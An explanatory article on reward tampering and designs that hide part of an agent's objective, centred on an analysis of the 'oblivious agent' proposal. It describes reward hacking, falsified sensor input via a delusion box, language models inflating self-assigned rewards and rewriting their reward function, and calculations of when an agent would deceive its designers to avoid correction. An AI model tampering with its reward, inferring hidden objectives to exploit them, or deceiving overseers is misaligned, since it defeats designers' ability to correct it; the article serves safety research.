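# Agent designs that limit learning about hidden reward or utility components

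## Reward, utility and the ways an agent can tamper with them

An agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions in pursuit of an objective. Designers usually express the objective as a number that the agent tries to maximize. If the agent can affect the process that produces the number, it may find changing that process easier than doing the task, which researchers call reward tampering. Several proposals for safer agents respond by keeping part of the objective out of the agent's reach. Depending on the proposal, the agent can use that part but not inspect it, must forget its scores, loses utility by learning about them, or gains nothing by changing how they are produced. These proposals all draw on concepts from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from scores.

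### Agents, reward and utility

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in a state S_t and the agent takes an action A_t. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state based on the current state and action. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. A reward function assigns a number, the reward R_t, to what the agent does or brings about. A standard agent looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

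A utility function is the function over states, or over whole histories of actions and observations, that an agent's choices maximise. For the standard agent, the utility of a history is the sum of the rewards in it, and some authors treat "reward" and "utility" as synonyms. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (Garcia, 2024) does so when it introduces the oblivious agent, whose utility function is partly hidden from it. But reward and utility can differ. An agent may receive no reward signal and still maximise a utility function that its designers wrote into it, and training with one reward function may produce an agent whose choices maximise something else.

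A small example from Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, makes the trouble concrete. A robot moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds by walking into them. Its designers want diamonds in a goal area and want rocks kept out. At every step a program computes

R_t = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area).

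The designers intend θ_diamond = +1 and θ_rock = −1. Each parameter has its own tile on the grid, and its value flips between +1 and −1 whenever the robot stands on that tile. The robot starts with the wrong values, which reward rocks instead of diamonds. A user stands on another tile, and visiting the user sets both parameters to their intended values.

If the goal area holds one diamond and one rock, the intended parameters give a reward of 1 − 1 = 0 per step, compared with 1 for a diamond alone. With both parameters set to +1, the diamond and rock together give 2, while a diamond alone still gives 1. An optimal standard agent therefore sets both parameters to +1 and pushes everything it can into the goal area, which increases the reward it observes but reduces the reward its designers intended.

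Trained agents do find this route. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) ran a common learning algorithm on a version of the grid with a single switch, which changed the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10. Without an added safeguard, the learner exploited the switch. This indicates that the standard algorithm has nothing to resist tampering. It isn't evidence of planning, because undirected exploration soon finds a switch in such a small grid.

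In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the theory's assumption that the mechanism providing rewards is outside the agent's environment. This assumption fails for an agent acting in the real world, because the computer that stores the reward is part of that world. They argue that the policy with the highest long-term reward is then to take over the mechanism. Their argument applies to an agent that actually maximises reward and understands where it comes from. Whether a particular trained system fits that description, and how closely, is an empirical question.

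### Tampering and reward hacking

Reward-function tampering changes the scoring rule, as when the robot steps on a parameter tile. Reward-input tampering falsifies the rule's input without changing the rule. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with a second grid, in which the robot and its reward function both receive information about only four nearby cells. One tile adds a fake diamond to this view, and the fake stays in view as the robot moves. The robot can fill all four cells with fake diamonds, walk to the goal area and collect the maximum reward without having moved a real diamond. Falsified input is also harder to check for, because the scoring rule is usually a program that anyone can run on a test case, whereas the relation between the world and a sensor reading takes a state of the world as its input.

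Whether an act counts as tampering depends on what the designers assumed. Everitt and colleagues start from the conditions under which the designers expect the reward function to be correct, and an agent tampers with the function when its influence makes one of those conditions fail. In the diamond grid, the conditions are that the robot stays off the parameter tiles and does not detour around the user. Visiting the user is therefore not tampering, even though it changes the reward function. A detour around the user leaves the function unchanged but is still tampering, because it prevents a correction. An observer who did not know which tiles represented the reward function could not identify either case from the robot's movements.

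Reward hacking differs from tampering in that the agent scores highly by exploiting a flaw in a badly specified reward function, without altering the function or its input. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), such an agent is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers specified it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, recounts a well-known case from a boat-racing game, in which the agent circled in a small lagoon, hit the same targets repeatedly, and lost every race. Bengio and colleagues compare reward hacking to legal tax avoidance, and tampering to a corporation trying to influence the legal process itself.

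Usage in the literature is looser than this. Opryshko and colleagues count the rock switch as reward hacking. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, use the older word "wireheading" for manipulation of the measurement process and class it as a subset of reward hacking. They still distinguish manipulation from flawed specification because a flawed specification calls for a better reward function, while manipulation calls for an architecture in which the agent does not control its reward signal. Most designs that restrict an agent's access to its objective are architectural remedies and do not fix a flawed reward function. Garcia, however, expects the oblivious agent to avoid reward hacking as well.

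### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) gave the first formal model of falsified input. It places a device called the delusion box between an agent and its world. The box applies a function d to each observation from the world and passes the result to the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action on the world and a program for the box. At the start, d is the identity function, so the agent sees the world as it is.

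Ring and Orseau then asked which of four idealised agents would use the box. The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation, so it programs the box to report 1 at every step. It need not be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability it assigns to the box, and r̄ the reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than p, and declining is worth less than p·r̄ + (1 − p). The agent will therefore use the box if p exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), and possibly at lower values of p. This threshold is two thirds when r̄ = 0.5 and about 0.91 when r̄ = 0.9, so it is higher for an agent that expects more reward without the box.

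A goal-seeking agent has no reward signal. Its utility is 1 when its observations meet a goal and 0 otherwise. It too uses the box, to show itself the shortest sequence of observations that counts as success. An agent that seeks to predict its observations uses the box to produce a predictable sequence. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, whose utility rises as it rules out hypotheses about its environment, has no lasting use for the box, because the box would hide that environment. Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments more than as full proofs. Their result for the knowledge-seeking agent assumes that it already knows its environment, but they expect a learning version to behave similarly.

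A utility that depends on observations is enough to make the delusion box attractive, so removing the reward signal does not protect against it. In Ring and Orseau's equations, the agent only gets values from its utility function and never reads the function's code. It could therefore use the delusion box just as well if the function were hidden in a black box, a component that returns outputs for inputs but whose workings nobody can inspect.

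The 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues offers a more general model that covers both hacking and tampering. Each state s has a true reward, which a corruption function C_s turns into an observed reward, and the agent sees only the observed reward. For example, if a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower, C_s maps every true reward to 1 when s is the shower. If the corruption function can be any function, no policy can guarantee much, because every policy's worst-case loss of true reward, relative to the best policy, is at least half the largest possible loss.

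Experiments with language models have since reproduced simple forms of falsified input. Africa and Ting had two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, perform a task and then grade their own answers, and in one condition the grade was the reward. In that condition, Llama's reward on summarisation rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. When an external score was the reward, its accuracy reached about 0.20. Self-assigned grades on this task exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they counted as reward and by about 0.55 when they did not. Overconfidence therefore explains a good part of the inflation, and the incentive explains the rest. Tampering was also as easy as possible in this experiment, because the model only had to write a higher number.

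In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) put larger models into a gridworld where the agent waters tomatoes and a bucket makes every cell look like a watered tomato. GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but 3.41 on the score that counted only tomatoes actually watered. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The gap shows that GPT-5-mini's behaviour produced falsified input, but because the prompts did not mention any reward, it does not show whether the model sought that input.

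There is less evidence of language models rewriting the scoring rule itself. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. In under 1 per cent of trials in new environments, the models rewrote their own reward function without having been trained to do so. Further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. The review cautions that such a series of tasks may not arise naturally.

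### How to read a causal influence diagram

Much of the later theory uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs for working out what an agent has reason to learn or influence. *Agent Incentives* (2021) defines such a diagram as a directed graph without cycles, with nodes for decisions, utilities and everything else. Everitt and colleagues draw decisions as squares, utilities as diamonds and the remaining nodes, called chance nodes, as circles. A solid arrow from X to Y means that X may affect Y. A dotted arrow into a decision is an information link, which means that the agent knows the value of the node the arrow comes from when it decides. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) formally defines a policy as a rule that gives the probability of each choice based only on those linked values.

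The robot's diagram has a row of circles for the states S1, S2 and S3, with an arrow from each to the next. A second row holds the reward parameters Θ1, Θ2 and Θ3, where each Θ stands for both θ values at that time. Each reward R_t has arrows from the state and the parameters, because the program computes it from both. An arrow runs from the robot's first action, A1, to S2 because the robot can push things, and another runs from A1 to Θ2 because it can step on a parameter tile. Θ2 also has an arrow from a circle for the parameters the designers intend, which is how the user's corrections enter the diagram. If the robot can see everything, dotted arrows run from S1 and Θ1 to A1.

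Two routes then lead from the first action to the reward that follows it:

- A1 → S2 → R2: the robot changes what is in the goal area.
- A1 → Θ2 → R2: the robot changes what the goal area is worth.

The designers want the agent's actions to affect reward through the state. An agent can have reason to influence a node only if the node lies on a directed path from one of its decisions to a utility, and Θ2 lies on such a path. If every path from a node to a utility runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain from influencing that node only by making it more informative about something else. Because arrows represent possible dependence, a diagram can rule out a motive but can't establish that the agent has one. To model input tampering, one adds an observation node between S2 and R2 and a node for the state of the camera. The possible tampering path then runs from A1 through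 the camera and the observation to R2.

In these graphs, what an agent knows is separate from what it can influence. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses "value of information" for variables that a decision-maker would benefit from knowing before it decides, and "instrumental control incentive" for variables that an agent can influence as a means to utility. If a designer erases the dotted arrow from Θ1 to A1, the robot no longer sees its parameters, but its action can still affect its reward through the path A1 → Θ2 → R2.

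### Four restrictions on an agent's access to its objective

Proposals for limiting what an agent can do with its own objective use four restrictions, which are easy to confuse because each seems to put the objective out of the agent's reach.

| Restriction | Change to the robot's diagram | Designs that use it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot read part of its objective | No dotted arrow from the parameters to any action | The oblivious agent; models trained without facts about their grader |
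| The agent cannot remember its scores | No dotted arrow from past rewards to later actions | The oblivious agent |
| The agent does not want to know the objective | Arrows unchanged; knowledge of the parameters lowers utility | The oblivious agent, through its knowledge penalty |
| The agent gains nothing by influencing the objective | No path from an action through the parameters to a reward, except by way of the agent's later actions | Reward learning that the agent cannot steer; agents that judge plans by their current reward function; training that gives no credit for influencing the reward process |

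A robot that cannot read its parameters can still discover them by pushing a rock into the goal area and noting the score, so a ban on reading must be paired with a ban on remembering. Even under both bans, the robot could ask the user for the parameters, and a penalty on knowledge is meant to remove its interest in the answer. These three restrictions leave the path through Θ2 in place, so the designer must block the parameter tiles some other way. Garcia stipulates that the oblivious agent can neither examine nor modify the hidden part of its utility function. Everitt and colleagues doubt that such barriers will hold as agents become more capable, and they prefer to remove the motive to tamper, so that the agent can be left free to read its reward function.

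The LessWrong post *policy restrictions and secret keeping ai* describes an agent that may see a secret but may follow only policies whose actions have zero mutual information with it, so nobody could learn anything about the secret by watching the agent. This design doesn't exactly fit any row of the table. The secret-keeping agent is closest to the agent that cannot read, because it has to act as if it did not know a password even after watching someone type it.

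## The oblivious agent: a utility function it can use but not read

The oblivious agent combines the bans on reading and remembering with a penalty on knowledge. Garcia starts from a standard agent, whose utility function u assigns a number to every state s of its environment. An idealised intention function, i(s), measures how well each state matches what the designers want. The designers do not know how to write i(s) down, so they give the agent u as a proxy, which allows reward hacking in states where u(s) is high and i(s) is very low.

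Garcia leaves the proxy as it is and changes the agent's access to it. The proxy becomes the hidden utility function, u′(s), and the architecture imposes three constraints:

- The agent can use u′ as a black box that returns a score for any state it is considering, but it can neither examine nor modify the function. The function appears nowhere in the agent's model of the world or of itself.
- Once the agent has decided on an action, it forgets the score of the state it is heading for. Garcia suggests hardware or software that holds the score only in volatile memory. The agent still remembers the sequence of past states.
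- The agent cannot delete anything from its memory by its own decision.

The agent's full utility is u(s, K) = −k(u′(s)) + u′(s), where K is what the agent knows and k is a knowledge penalty that grows as the agent learns more about u′. Garcia also assumes that the agent can form its own estimate of the designers' intentions, which it uses to predict when they will correct it.

The ban on access prevents the agent from rewriting u′ to give every state the top score. Garcia calls the design an "anti-Gödel machine", after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a proposed program that can inspect and rewrite all of its own code.

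Forgetting keeps the agent willing to act. Every action leads to a state whose score the agent has just looked up. If it remembered those scores, each action would add to its knowledge and lower its utility, so doing nothing might be its best option.

Without the ban on deletion, the agent could learn something useful about u′, exploit it, and then erase it to recover the utility it lost to the penalty. Forgetting the scores does not violate the ban, because the architecture erases them and the agent has no control over this.

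### One decision, step by step

Suppose the designers of the diamond-pushing robot seal its scoring program in a black box. As they intended, the program gives +1 for each diamond and −1 for each rock in the goal area. The goal area is empty, and the robot can push a diamond in, push a rock in, or wait. A push works nine times in ten and otherwise changes nothing.

1. The robot uses its model of the world to predict the state that each action would produce.
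2. It submits these states to the box, which returns 1 for the diamond, −1 for the rock and 0 for waiting.
3. It estimates what each state would cost it in knowledge. It expects the designers to accept the diamond but object to the rock, and their objection would tell it something about u′. If that knowledge costs 2, the rock state is worth −1 − 2 = −3.
4. It weighs each result by its probability. Pushing the diamond is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, pushing the rock is worth 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7, and waiting is worth 0.
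5. It pushes the diamond, and the architecture erases the score of 1.

The robot has to hold several scores at once to compare them, and nothing in the design limits how many states it may submit before it acts, so it could submit thousands and fit a formula to the scores. Also, as Garcia words the design, the agent must forget only the score of the state it chose. If the robot keeps the −1 it received for a state with one rock and no diamonds, and knows that the program adds up values for rocks and diamonds, it has learned the exact value of a rock.

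A designer could fix the second problem by erasing every score after each decision. The designer could instead move the comparison inside the box, so that only the winning action comes out. This would also stop the robot from collecting scores before it acts, but the knowledge penalty and the probabilities would have to move into the box too, because the comparison depends on them.

### What remembered choices reveal

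Even if the architecture erases every score, the agent can still learn about its utility function from its record of past choices. Everitt and colleagues diagram an agent that cannot see its reward parameter, and they let its later actions depend on past states, actions and rewards because all of these are informative about the parameter. Forgetting scores removes only the links from past rewards. Past actions remain informative because the agent used the scores to choose them. For example, an agent that remembers choosing A over B and B over C knows how the three rank.

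Garcia says that the agent remembers past states but doesn't say that it remembers the alternatives it rejected. The agent could often reconstruct them from its model of the world. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a standard method of inferring rewards from observed choices assumes complete information about the available options. An agent studying its own record would have much of that information, which gives it an advantage over an outside observer.

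Research on reward learning, in which an algorithm infers a reward function from behaviour or preferences, helps show how much such a record can reveal. A reward function is partially identifiable if several candidates fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what various kinds of data leave undetermined. Error-free comparisons between outcomes reveal only their order. From such choices the robot could learn that a diamond beats an empty goal area, which beats a rock, but not whether a rock lowers utility as much as a diamond raises it.

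Choices between gambles reveal more, and the oblivious agent makes them whenever its actions might fail. Suppose the robot can either wait or try a risky push that delivers a diamond with probability p and a rock otherwise, and the knowledge penalty is the same either way. If a rock is as bad as a diamond is good, the robot pushes when p exceeds 0.5. If a rock is three times as bad, it pushes only when p exceeds 0.75. The gambles it takes and declines therefore reveal the ratio. More generally, Skalse and colleagues show that choices between gambles determine the values of outcomes up to the choice of a zero point and a unit. The robot could not tell values of +1 and −1 from values of +10 and −10, because both produce the same choices.

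The knowledge penalty could reveal the unit as well. Garcia describes the penalty as the known component of the agent's utility. If the agent knows the penalty's size on the same scale as u′, and accepts a penalty of 3 to reach A instead of B, it can infer that A's hidden score is more than 3 points higher than B's. A single leaked score can also remove ambiguity. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* describes a preference model in which many reward functions generally fit the same comparisons equally well, but only one fits once the reward for a reference action is known.

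Random choices can reveal more about reward than error-free ones. In a common model, the probability of choosing A over B is exp(βG_A) / (exp(βG_A) + exp(βG_B)), where G is the total reward from each option and β sets how consistently the chooser picks the better one. An agent that picks A over B 73 per cent of the time, and B over C 88 per cent of the time, can infer that the second gap in value is about twice the first. Skalse and colleagues warn that this result depends heavily on the exact form of the randomness and on unlimited data. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) adds that if choices also reflect limited attention and default responses, the probabilities alone cannot separate these from reward. An oblivious agent would therefore need to know why its choices varied before it could learn much from how often it made each one.

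Some features of a reward function never show up in behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers an agent that maximises a discounted sum of rewards with some randomness in its choices. The agent's behaviour identifies the reward only up to a "potential", a bonus that it gains on entering a state and loses on leaving, which changes the individual rewards but not the behaviour. Comparisons also provide no information about options that nobody compared, a limit that *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) stresses for models trained on human preferences. The robot would learn nothing from its record about a new kind of object it had never considered pushing. Skalse and colleagues suggest that data from several environments could reduce the ambiguity, so an agent that works in many settings would probably learn more about u′ from its own behaviour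 than one confined to a single grid.

The remaining ambiguity offers little protection, because the zero point, the unit and the potential do not affect which plan is best. An agent that recovered everything else could plan as well as one that had read the code. Knowing only the order of outcomes is less useful, because an agent facing uncertain outcomes also needs to know how much better one is than another.

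Garcia accepts that the agent could reason about u′ from a sequence of its own actions, but argues that it would choose not to. He treats such reasoning as an action that changes the agent's state only by increasing its knowledge of u′. This knowledge lowers the agent's utility and the agent can never delete it, so a rational agent does not start reasoning about u′.

This reply makes secrecy depend on the agent's preferences, although the architecture was supposed to provide it. The reply also depends on what the penalty counts as knowledge. If k counts all the information in memory that bears on u′, a record of choosing A over B and B over C is already penalised as much as the conclusion that A beats C. Reasoning then adds no penalty, and every informative choice lowers the agent's utility, which is the problem forgetting was meant to solve. If k counts only conclusions the agent has drawn,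 the agent can act freely and avoid drawing them, but it has to recognise a revealing line of thought before completing it. Garcia gives no formula for k that would settle which of these it counts.

The reply also assumes that reasoning changes only what the agent knows. But a rough copy of u′ might also help the agent plan faster, and the penalty would have to outweigh that benefit. Together, the constraints slow the agent's learning about u′, but they do not keep u′ hidden from an agent that has a reason to look for it.

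### A sealed function with open inputs

If the seal holds, it stops the agent from changing u′. It has to protect both the function and the route designers use to update it. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent designs its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always returns the maximum. Designers can remove this route by making u′ permanent, but then nobody can improve a bad proxy later.

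Sealing the function does not protect its inputs. Garcia's account of reward tampering includes a rigged sensor that constantly reports the object the agent is rewarded for finding, and a sealed u′ would still return a high number for that report.

The agent's incentive to deceive itself depends on what its utility function scores. If the function scores predicted observations, the agent can gain by falsifying them, as Ring and Orseau's agents did with the delusion box. If it scores predicted states of the world, a plan to fool the camera earns nothing, because the predicted state contains a fooled camera and no diamonds. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) takes the second approach by defining utility on the agent's learned model of its environment. Everitt and colleagues observe that the paper shows how this solves the delusion-box problem only in specific cases.

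Garcia defines u′ over states of the environment, so the oblivious agent formally belongs with the second approach. A real black box, however, would receive a description of a state, in whatever format the agent's model uses. The designers would have to write a function that finds diamonds in that description, even if the format changes as the agent learns. The agent would also be searching for descriptions with high scores, and some could score high because of errors in u′, even when there are no diamonds.

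Protection against false inputs therefore has to come from the agent's incentives. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, propose a constraint on actions, defined by the agent's own beliefs, that removes the incentive to shortcut the reward sensor. The oblivious agent has no such constraint. Its only deterrent is the prospect that its designers will notice the false input and correct it, teaching it something about u′, so it has little reason to avoid a deception it expects nobody to notice.

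The wider problem of tampering with utility functions predates Garcia's proposal. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2013), Yampolskiy surveyed ways to protect the integrity of an agent's utility function. He concluded that tampering remained unsolved for rational, self-improving agents above a certain level of capability.

### The constraints in a trained neural network

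Garcia thinks the three constraints are "likely trivial" to implement in a traditional agent. Such an agent's utility function can be a separate routine that the planner calls, and a programmer can control which other routines read it and how long its output stays in memory.

Many agents built from neural networks have no such routine. During training, a program outside the network computes the reward, and a learning algorithm uses it to adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. After training, the network turns inputs into actions and can neither read nor query the reward function, so "use but not read" does not describe it. Anything the network has learned about the reward is stored in its weights, mixed with everything else it has learned.

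The forgetting constraint conflicts with training itself. Adjusting the weights is how the network learns from a score, so a network that retained nothing from its scores would not learn the task. In some cases the trained network's behaviour preserves the information in a readable form. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the relation for an agent whose choices follow a standard model of randomness:

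log(π(a|s) / π(a′|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q is the long-run value of taking it. If the agent takes one action twice as often as another, their values differ by log 2, or about 0.69. Anyone who can see such an agent's action probabilities can calculate these differences, and so could the agent if it had access to its own probabilities.

Some methods for training language models never create a separate reward function. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains the model on pairs of answers and expresses the reward through the log-odds of the model's own outputs. The designer therefore has no separate function to hide from the model, because the reward exists only in the model itself.

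A designer can easily apply the ban on deletion to notes that an agent keeps in a file by withholding permission to erase them. The ban hardly applies to the network's weights, because later training can overwrite what earlier training taught, and the network does not control what is overwritten.

The closest match to Garcia's architecture is a system that keeps a separate scorer at run time. For example, a language model could write several answers, a second model score them, and an ordinary program output the highest-scoring one. The model that writes the answers does not need to see the scores.

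*Discovering Agents* analyses a related arrangement from reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses actions on the advice of a critic. The critic estimates the expected reward for each action, and its objective is to make these estimates match the actual reward. A designer could hide the reward function from the actor, which needs only the estimates. But the critic has to learn about the reward to estimate it well, so a knowledge penalty on the whole system would penalise accurate estimates. The designer would have to apply the penalty to the actor alone and prevent the actor from learning what the critic knows. This is difficult when the two share part of a network, as they often do.

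Garcia writes that it is not clear whether his strategies apply to language models, and he calls it paramount to find out because he expects people to adopt these models widely.

### The standing of the proposal

Garcia, the paper's sole author, released it as a preprint in February 2024. He argues from definitions and inequalities and reports no experiments. For future tests, he suggests the Machiavelli benchmark, which measures trade-offs between reward and ethical behaviour, once agents can model other people's intentions well enough.

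In September 2024, the computer science bibliography dblp listed Garcia's paper only as a preprint. Capybasilisk (2024), in *[LINKPOST] Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* shared its abstract on the forum LessWrong, where the post still had no comments in October 2025. No published reply, follow-up or implementation seems to exist. The design has therefore had little public scrutiny, though this doesn't count against the argument.

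The leakage problem, at least, would be easy to test. A researcher could prevent the diamond-pushing robot from reading its scoring program, erase every score after each decision, and train a second program to predict the scores from the robot's memory. The second program's accuracy would show how much information about the hidden function had leaked despite the constraints.

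## Would an oblivious agent do what its designers want?

Hiding a flawed utility function does not improve it, so Garcia's case for good behaviour rests on the knowledge penalty k, which the agent's full utility subtracts from the hidden score:

u(s, K) = u′(s) − k(u′(s)).

He reasons that designers will correct an agent whose behaviour they dislike, and that correcting it requires giving it information about what it did wrong. This information reveals part of u′, which lowers the agent's utility. A rational agent would therefore avoid correction by doing what it thinks its designers intend.

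Garcia assumes that, summed over all states, the agent's estimate of its designers' intentions, i′, is closer to the true intention function i than the agent's own utility function is. He points out that people already assume this when they worry that an AI will deceive its designers or evade its off switch, because it could do neither without predicting what the designers would object to.

He concludes that an oblivious agent will not hack or tamper with its reward, gather resources for their own sake, or carry a wrong goal into a new environment, unless it also deceives its designers or prevents them from intervening. The proposal's success therefore depends on whether the agent would deceive or obstruct its designers.

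### Compliance when correction is certain

Let s_D be a state that the designers would disapprove of but that has a high hidden score, and let s_A be a nearby state that they would approve of but that scores lower. P(s) is the probability that they correct the agent in state s. To keep the formulas short, k here stands for the penalty that a correction brings, which may differ between states. By Garcia's inequality 4, the agent chooses the disapproved state if and only if

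P(s_D)[u′(s_D) − k] + [1 − P(s_D)]u′(s_D) > P(s_A)[u′(s_A) − k] + [1 − P(s_A)]u′(s_A).

Each side is an expected utility. The agent gets the hidden score whether or not the designers correct it, but incurs the penalty only if they do, so each side equals the hidden score minus the penalty times the probability of correction.

Garcia then takes correction to be almost certain in s_D and almost impossible in s_A, which gives inequality 5:

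u′(s_D) − k > u′(s_A).

The designers want inequality 5 to be false. Suppose the disapproved state has a hidden score of 10, the approved state has a score of 2, and the penalty is 100. The disapproved state is then worth 10 − 100 = −90, which is below 2, so the agent complies. Any penalty above 8, the gap between the two scores, would be enough. Garcia correctly calls it trivial to restrict the ranges of u′ and k so that the inequality never holds. For example, if all hidden scores lie between 0 and 10, any penalty above 10 is enough.

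Inequality 5 shows only that the agent avoids correction. He also draws the stronger conclusion that the agent will align itself with its designers whatever its hidden function is, even one unrelated to what they want. Suppose u′ counts left turns and the designers want diamonds in the goal area. The robot will choose the state with the most left turns among those that provoke no correction. It has no reason to push a diamond unless the designers also correct it for failing to push diamonds. In that case their corrections specify the whole task, and u′ contributes nothing useful.

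The argument also holds only if the designers are more likely to intervene in states that look worse to them. Garcia models this by taking P(s), the probability of correction, to be inversely proportional to i′(s). But people can correct only what they notice and understand. If a harmful side effect will take years to appear, P(s) is low even if the designers would strongly object, and the agent can cause the harm without deceiving anyone.

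### When deception pays

Inequality 6 covers an agent that tries to make its designers mistake the disapproved state for the approved one. Let p be the probability that this works. If it fails, the agent ends up in a state s_F, where the designers correct it. The agent attempts the deception if and only if

p × u′(s_D) + (1 − p)[u′(s_F) − k] > u′(s_A).

If the penalty is the only consequence of failed deception, the hidden score is still 10 when the deception fails. With a penalty of 100, the condition becomes 10 − 100(1 − p) > 2, so deception has the higher expected score when p exceeds 0.92. If the designers also undo the agent's work, reducing the hidden score to 0, the threshold rises only to about 0.927. In general, when the penalty is the only consequence, the threshold is 1 − (gap in hidden scores ÷ penalty).

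| Penalty | Deception pays when its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.992 |
| 10,000 | 0.9992 |

Inequality 7 reverses the direction of inequality 6. It correctly states that for any p below 1, the designers can choose a penalty large enough to make deception worse than compliance. In the example, they need a penalty above 8/(1 − p), which is 8,000 when p is 0.999. Garcia concludes that honesty is always the better strategy for an agent without absolute confidence in its ability to deceive, but this does not follow, because no fixed finite penalty suffices for every p below 1. The designers have to set the penalty before they know how good at deception the agent will become.

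Garcia accepts that his method could not align an "oracle", an agent that deceives with certainty. He doubts that such an agent is a threat, because no real agent observes everything. With a penalty of 100, however, an agent needs only a 92 per cent chance of success. This chance, p, is the agent's own estimate, so an overconfident agent may attempt deceptions that usually fail.

The designers could respond with an enormous penalty, but this might stop the agent from working. Inequality 5 leaves out the chance that they correct approved behaviour because it is close to zero, but the agent's expected loss is that chance multiplied by the penalty. Suppose they mistakenly correct good work 1 per cent of the time. With a penalty of 100, the approved state is worth 2 − 1 = 1. With a penalty of 1,000, it is worth 2 − 10 = −8. If idleness scores 0 and draws no correction, the agent would then rather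 do nothing.

Let c be the probability that the designers mistakenly correct good work. The penalty must satisfy k(1 − p − c) > 8 to make compliance better than deception, and kc < 2 to make compliance better than idleness. Both are possible only if c is less than (1 − p)/5. If the designers catch one deception in a hundred, they must mistakenly correct good work less than once in five hundred times. An infinite penalty would not solve this, because every option with any chance of correction would then be infinitely bad and the agent could not rank those options.

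### Whether intelligence helps

Garcia claims that alignment becomes more likely as the agent becomes more intelligent, whereas other alignment strategies become less effective. He expects the design to perform poorly while the agent has a poor model of its designers, and well once it can follow their reasoning.

This is partly plausible, because a weak agent will blunder into states that its designers dislike, and a better model of them would prevent those mistakes. But knowing what people will object to also helps an agent work out what they will fail to notice, so intelligence can raise p as well as improve i′. In the example, the agent stays honest as p rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Its designers see only good behaviour and may come to trust it, but it starts to deceive them when p passes 0.92.

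Better oversight could keep p low, and Garcia's claim would hold as long as the penalty stayed above 8/(1 − p). He gives no argument that oversight will improve as fast as the agent does. The designers would also need to estimate p for an agent that might gain by hiding its abilities.

### What a correction reveals

Designers correct departures from their intentions, which in reward hacking conflict with the agent's hidden utility function. A correction therefore need not give the agent information about that function, although Garcia says it necessarily does. When the designers object to the disapproved state, the agent learns that i(s_D) is low, as it had already predicted, but not that u′(s_D) is 10. If it took the objection as a sign of a low hidden score, it would form a false belief about u′.

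The agent can learn about u′ from the objection if u′ resembles i, as it will when the designers have written a reasonable proxy. But then anything the agent learns about i also gives it information about u′, including what it learns by building i′, the model it needs to predict corrections. The penalty therefore discourages the agent from understanding its designers. If u′ is unrelated to i, the agent can build i′ without penalty, but it learns nothing about u′ from the designers' objections. The argument is therefore weakest when the hidden function is unrelated to the designers' intentions, which is the case Garcia presents as its most striking result.

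Another difficulty is that a correction gives the agent information only to the extent that the agent could not have predicted it. In inequality 5, the agent complies because it is almost certain that the designers would correct it, so the fact of a correction would tell it almost nothing. It might still learn from the details, but an agent with a better model of its designers could predict more of those too. Suppose this reduces what it would learn by 95 per cent, and the penalty falls in proportion, from 100 to 5. The disapproved state is then worth 10 − 5 = 5, which is more than 2, so the agent chooses it openly.

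The designers could guarantee a penalty by disclosing a fixed portion of u′'s code with every correction. They could also subtract 100 from the agent's utility each time they correct it, without measuring knowledge. Inequalities 4 to 7 would be unchanged, because they don't require u′ to be hidden and use k only as the amount the agent loses when someone corrects it.

The knowledge penalty has one advantage over a plain fine. The evidence of a correction is recorded in the agent's memory, which the agent cannot erase, whereas a fine depends on a signal that the agent might block. But some component has to work out how much the memory reveals about u′, and the designers would have to protect that component as carefully as u′ itself.

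### Knowledge the agent already has

The penalty can deter an agent only while the agent has something left to learn. Suppose the penalty for full knowledge of u′ is 100, and the agent has already incurred 95 of it through earlier corrections and the record of its own choices. Another correction can add at most 5. Even if it adds all 5, the disapproved state is worth 10 − 95 − 5 = −90 and the approved one 2 − 95 = −93, so the agent chooses the disapproved state. The 95 is subtracted from both, so it doesn't affect the choice. In this example, the penalty stops deterring the agent once less than 8 of it remains.

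The ban on deleting memories makes this loss of deterrence permanent. Each informative correction leaves less for the next one to reveal, and the agent can learn only a finite amount about a function with a finite description. The designers could write a new hidden function after each correction, which would make the agent's old knowledge obsolete. But if the penalty covered only the current function, an agent with a large accumulated penalty would have a reason to provoke a correction to reset it.

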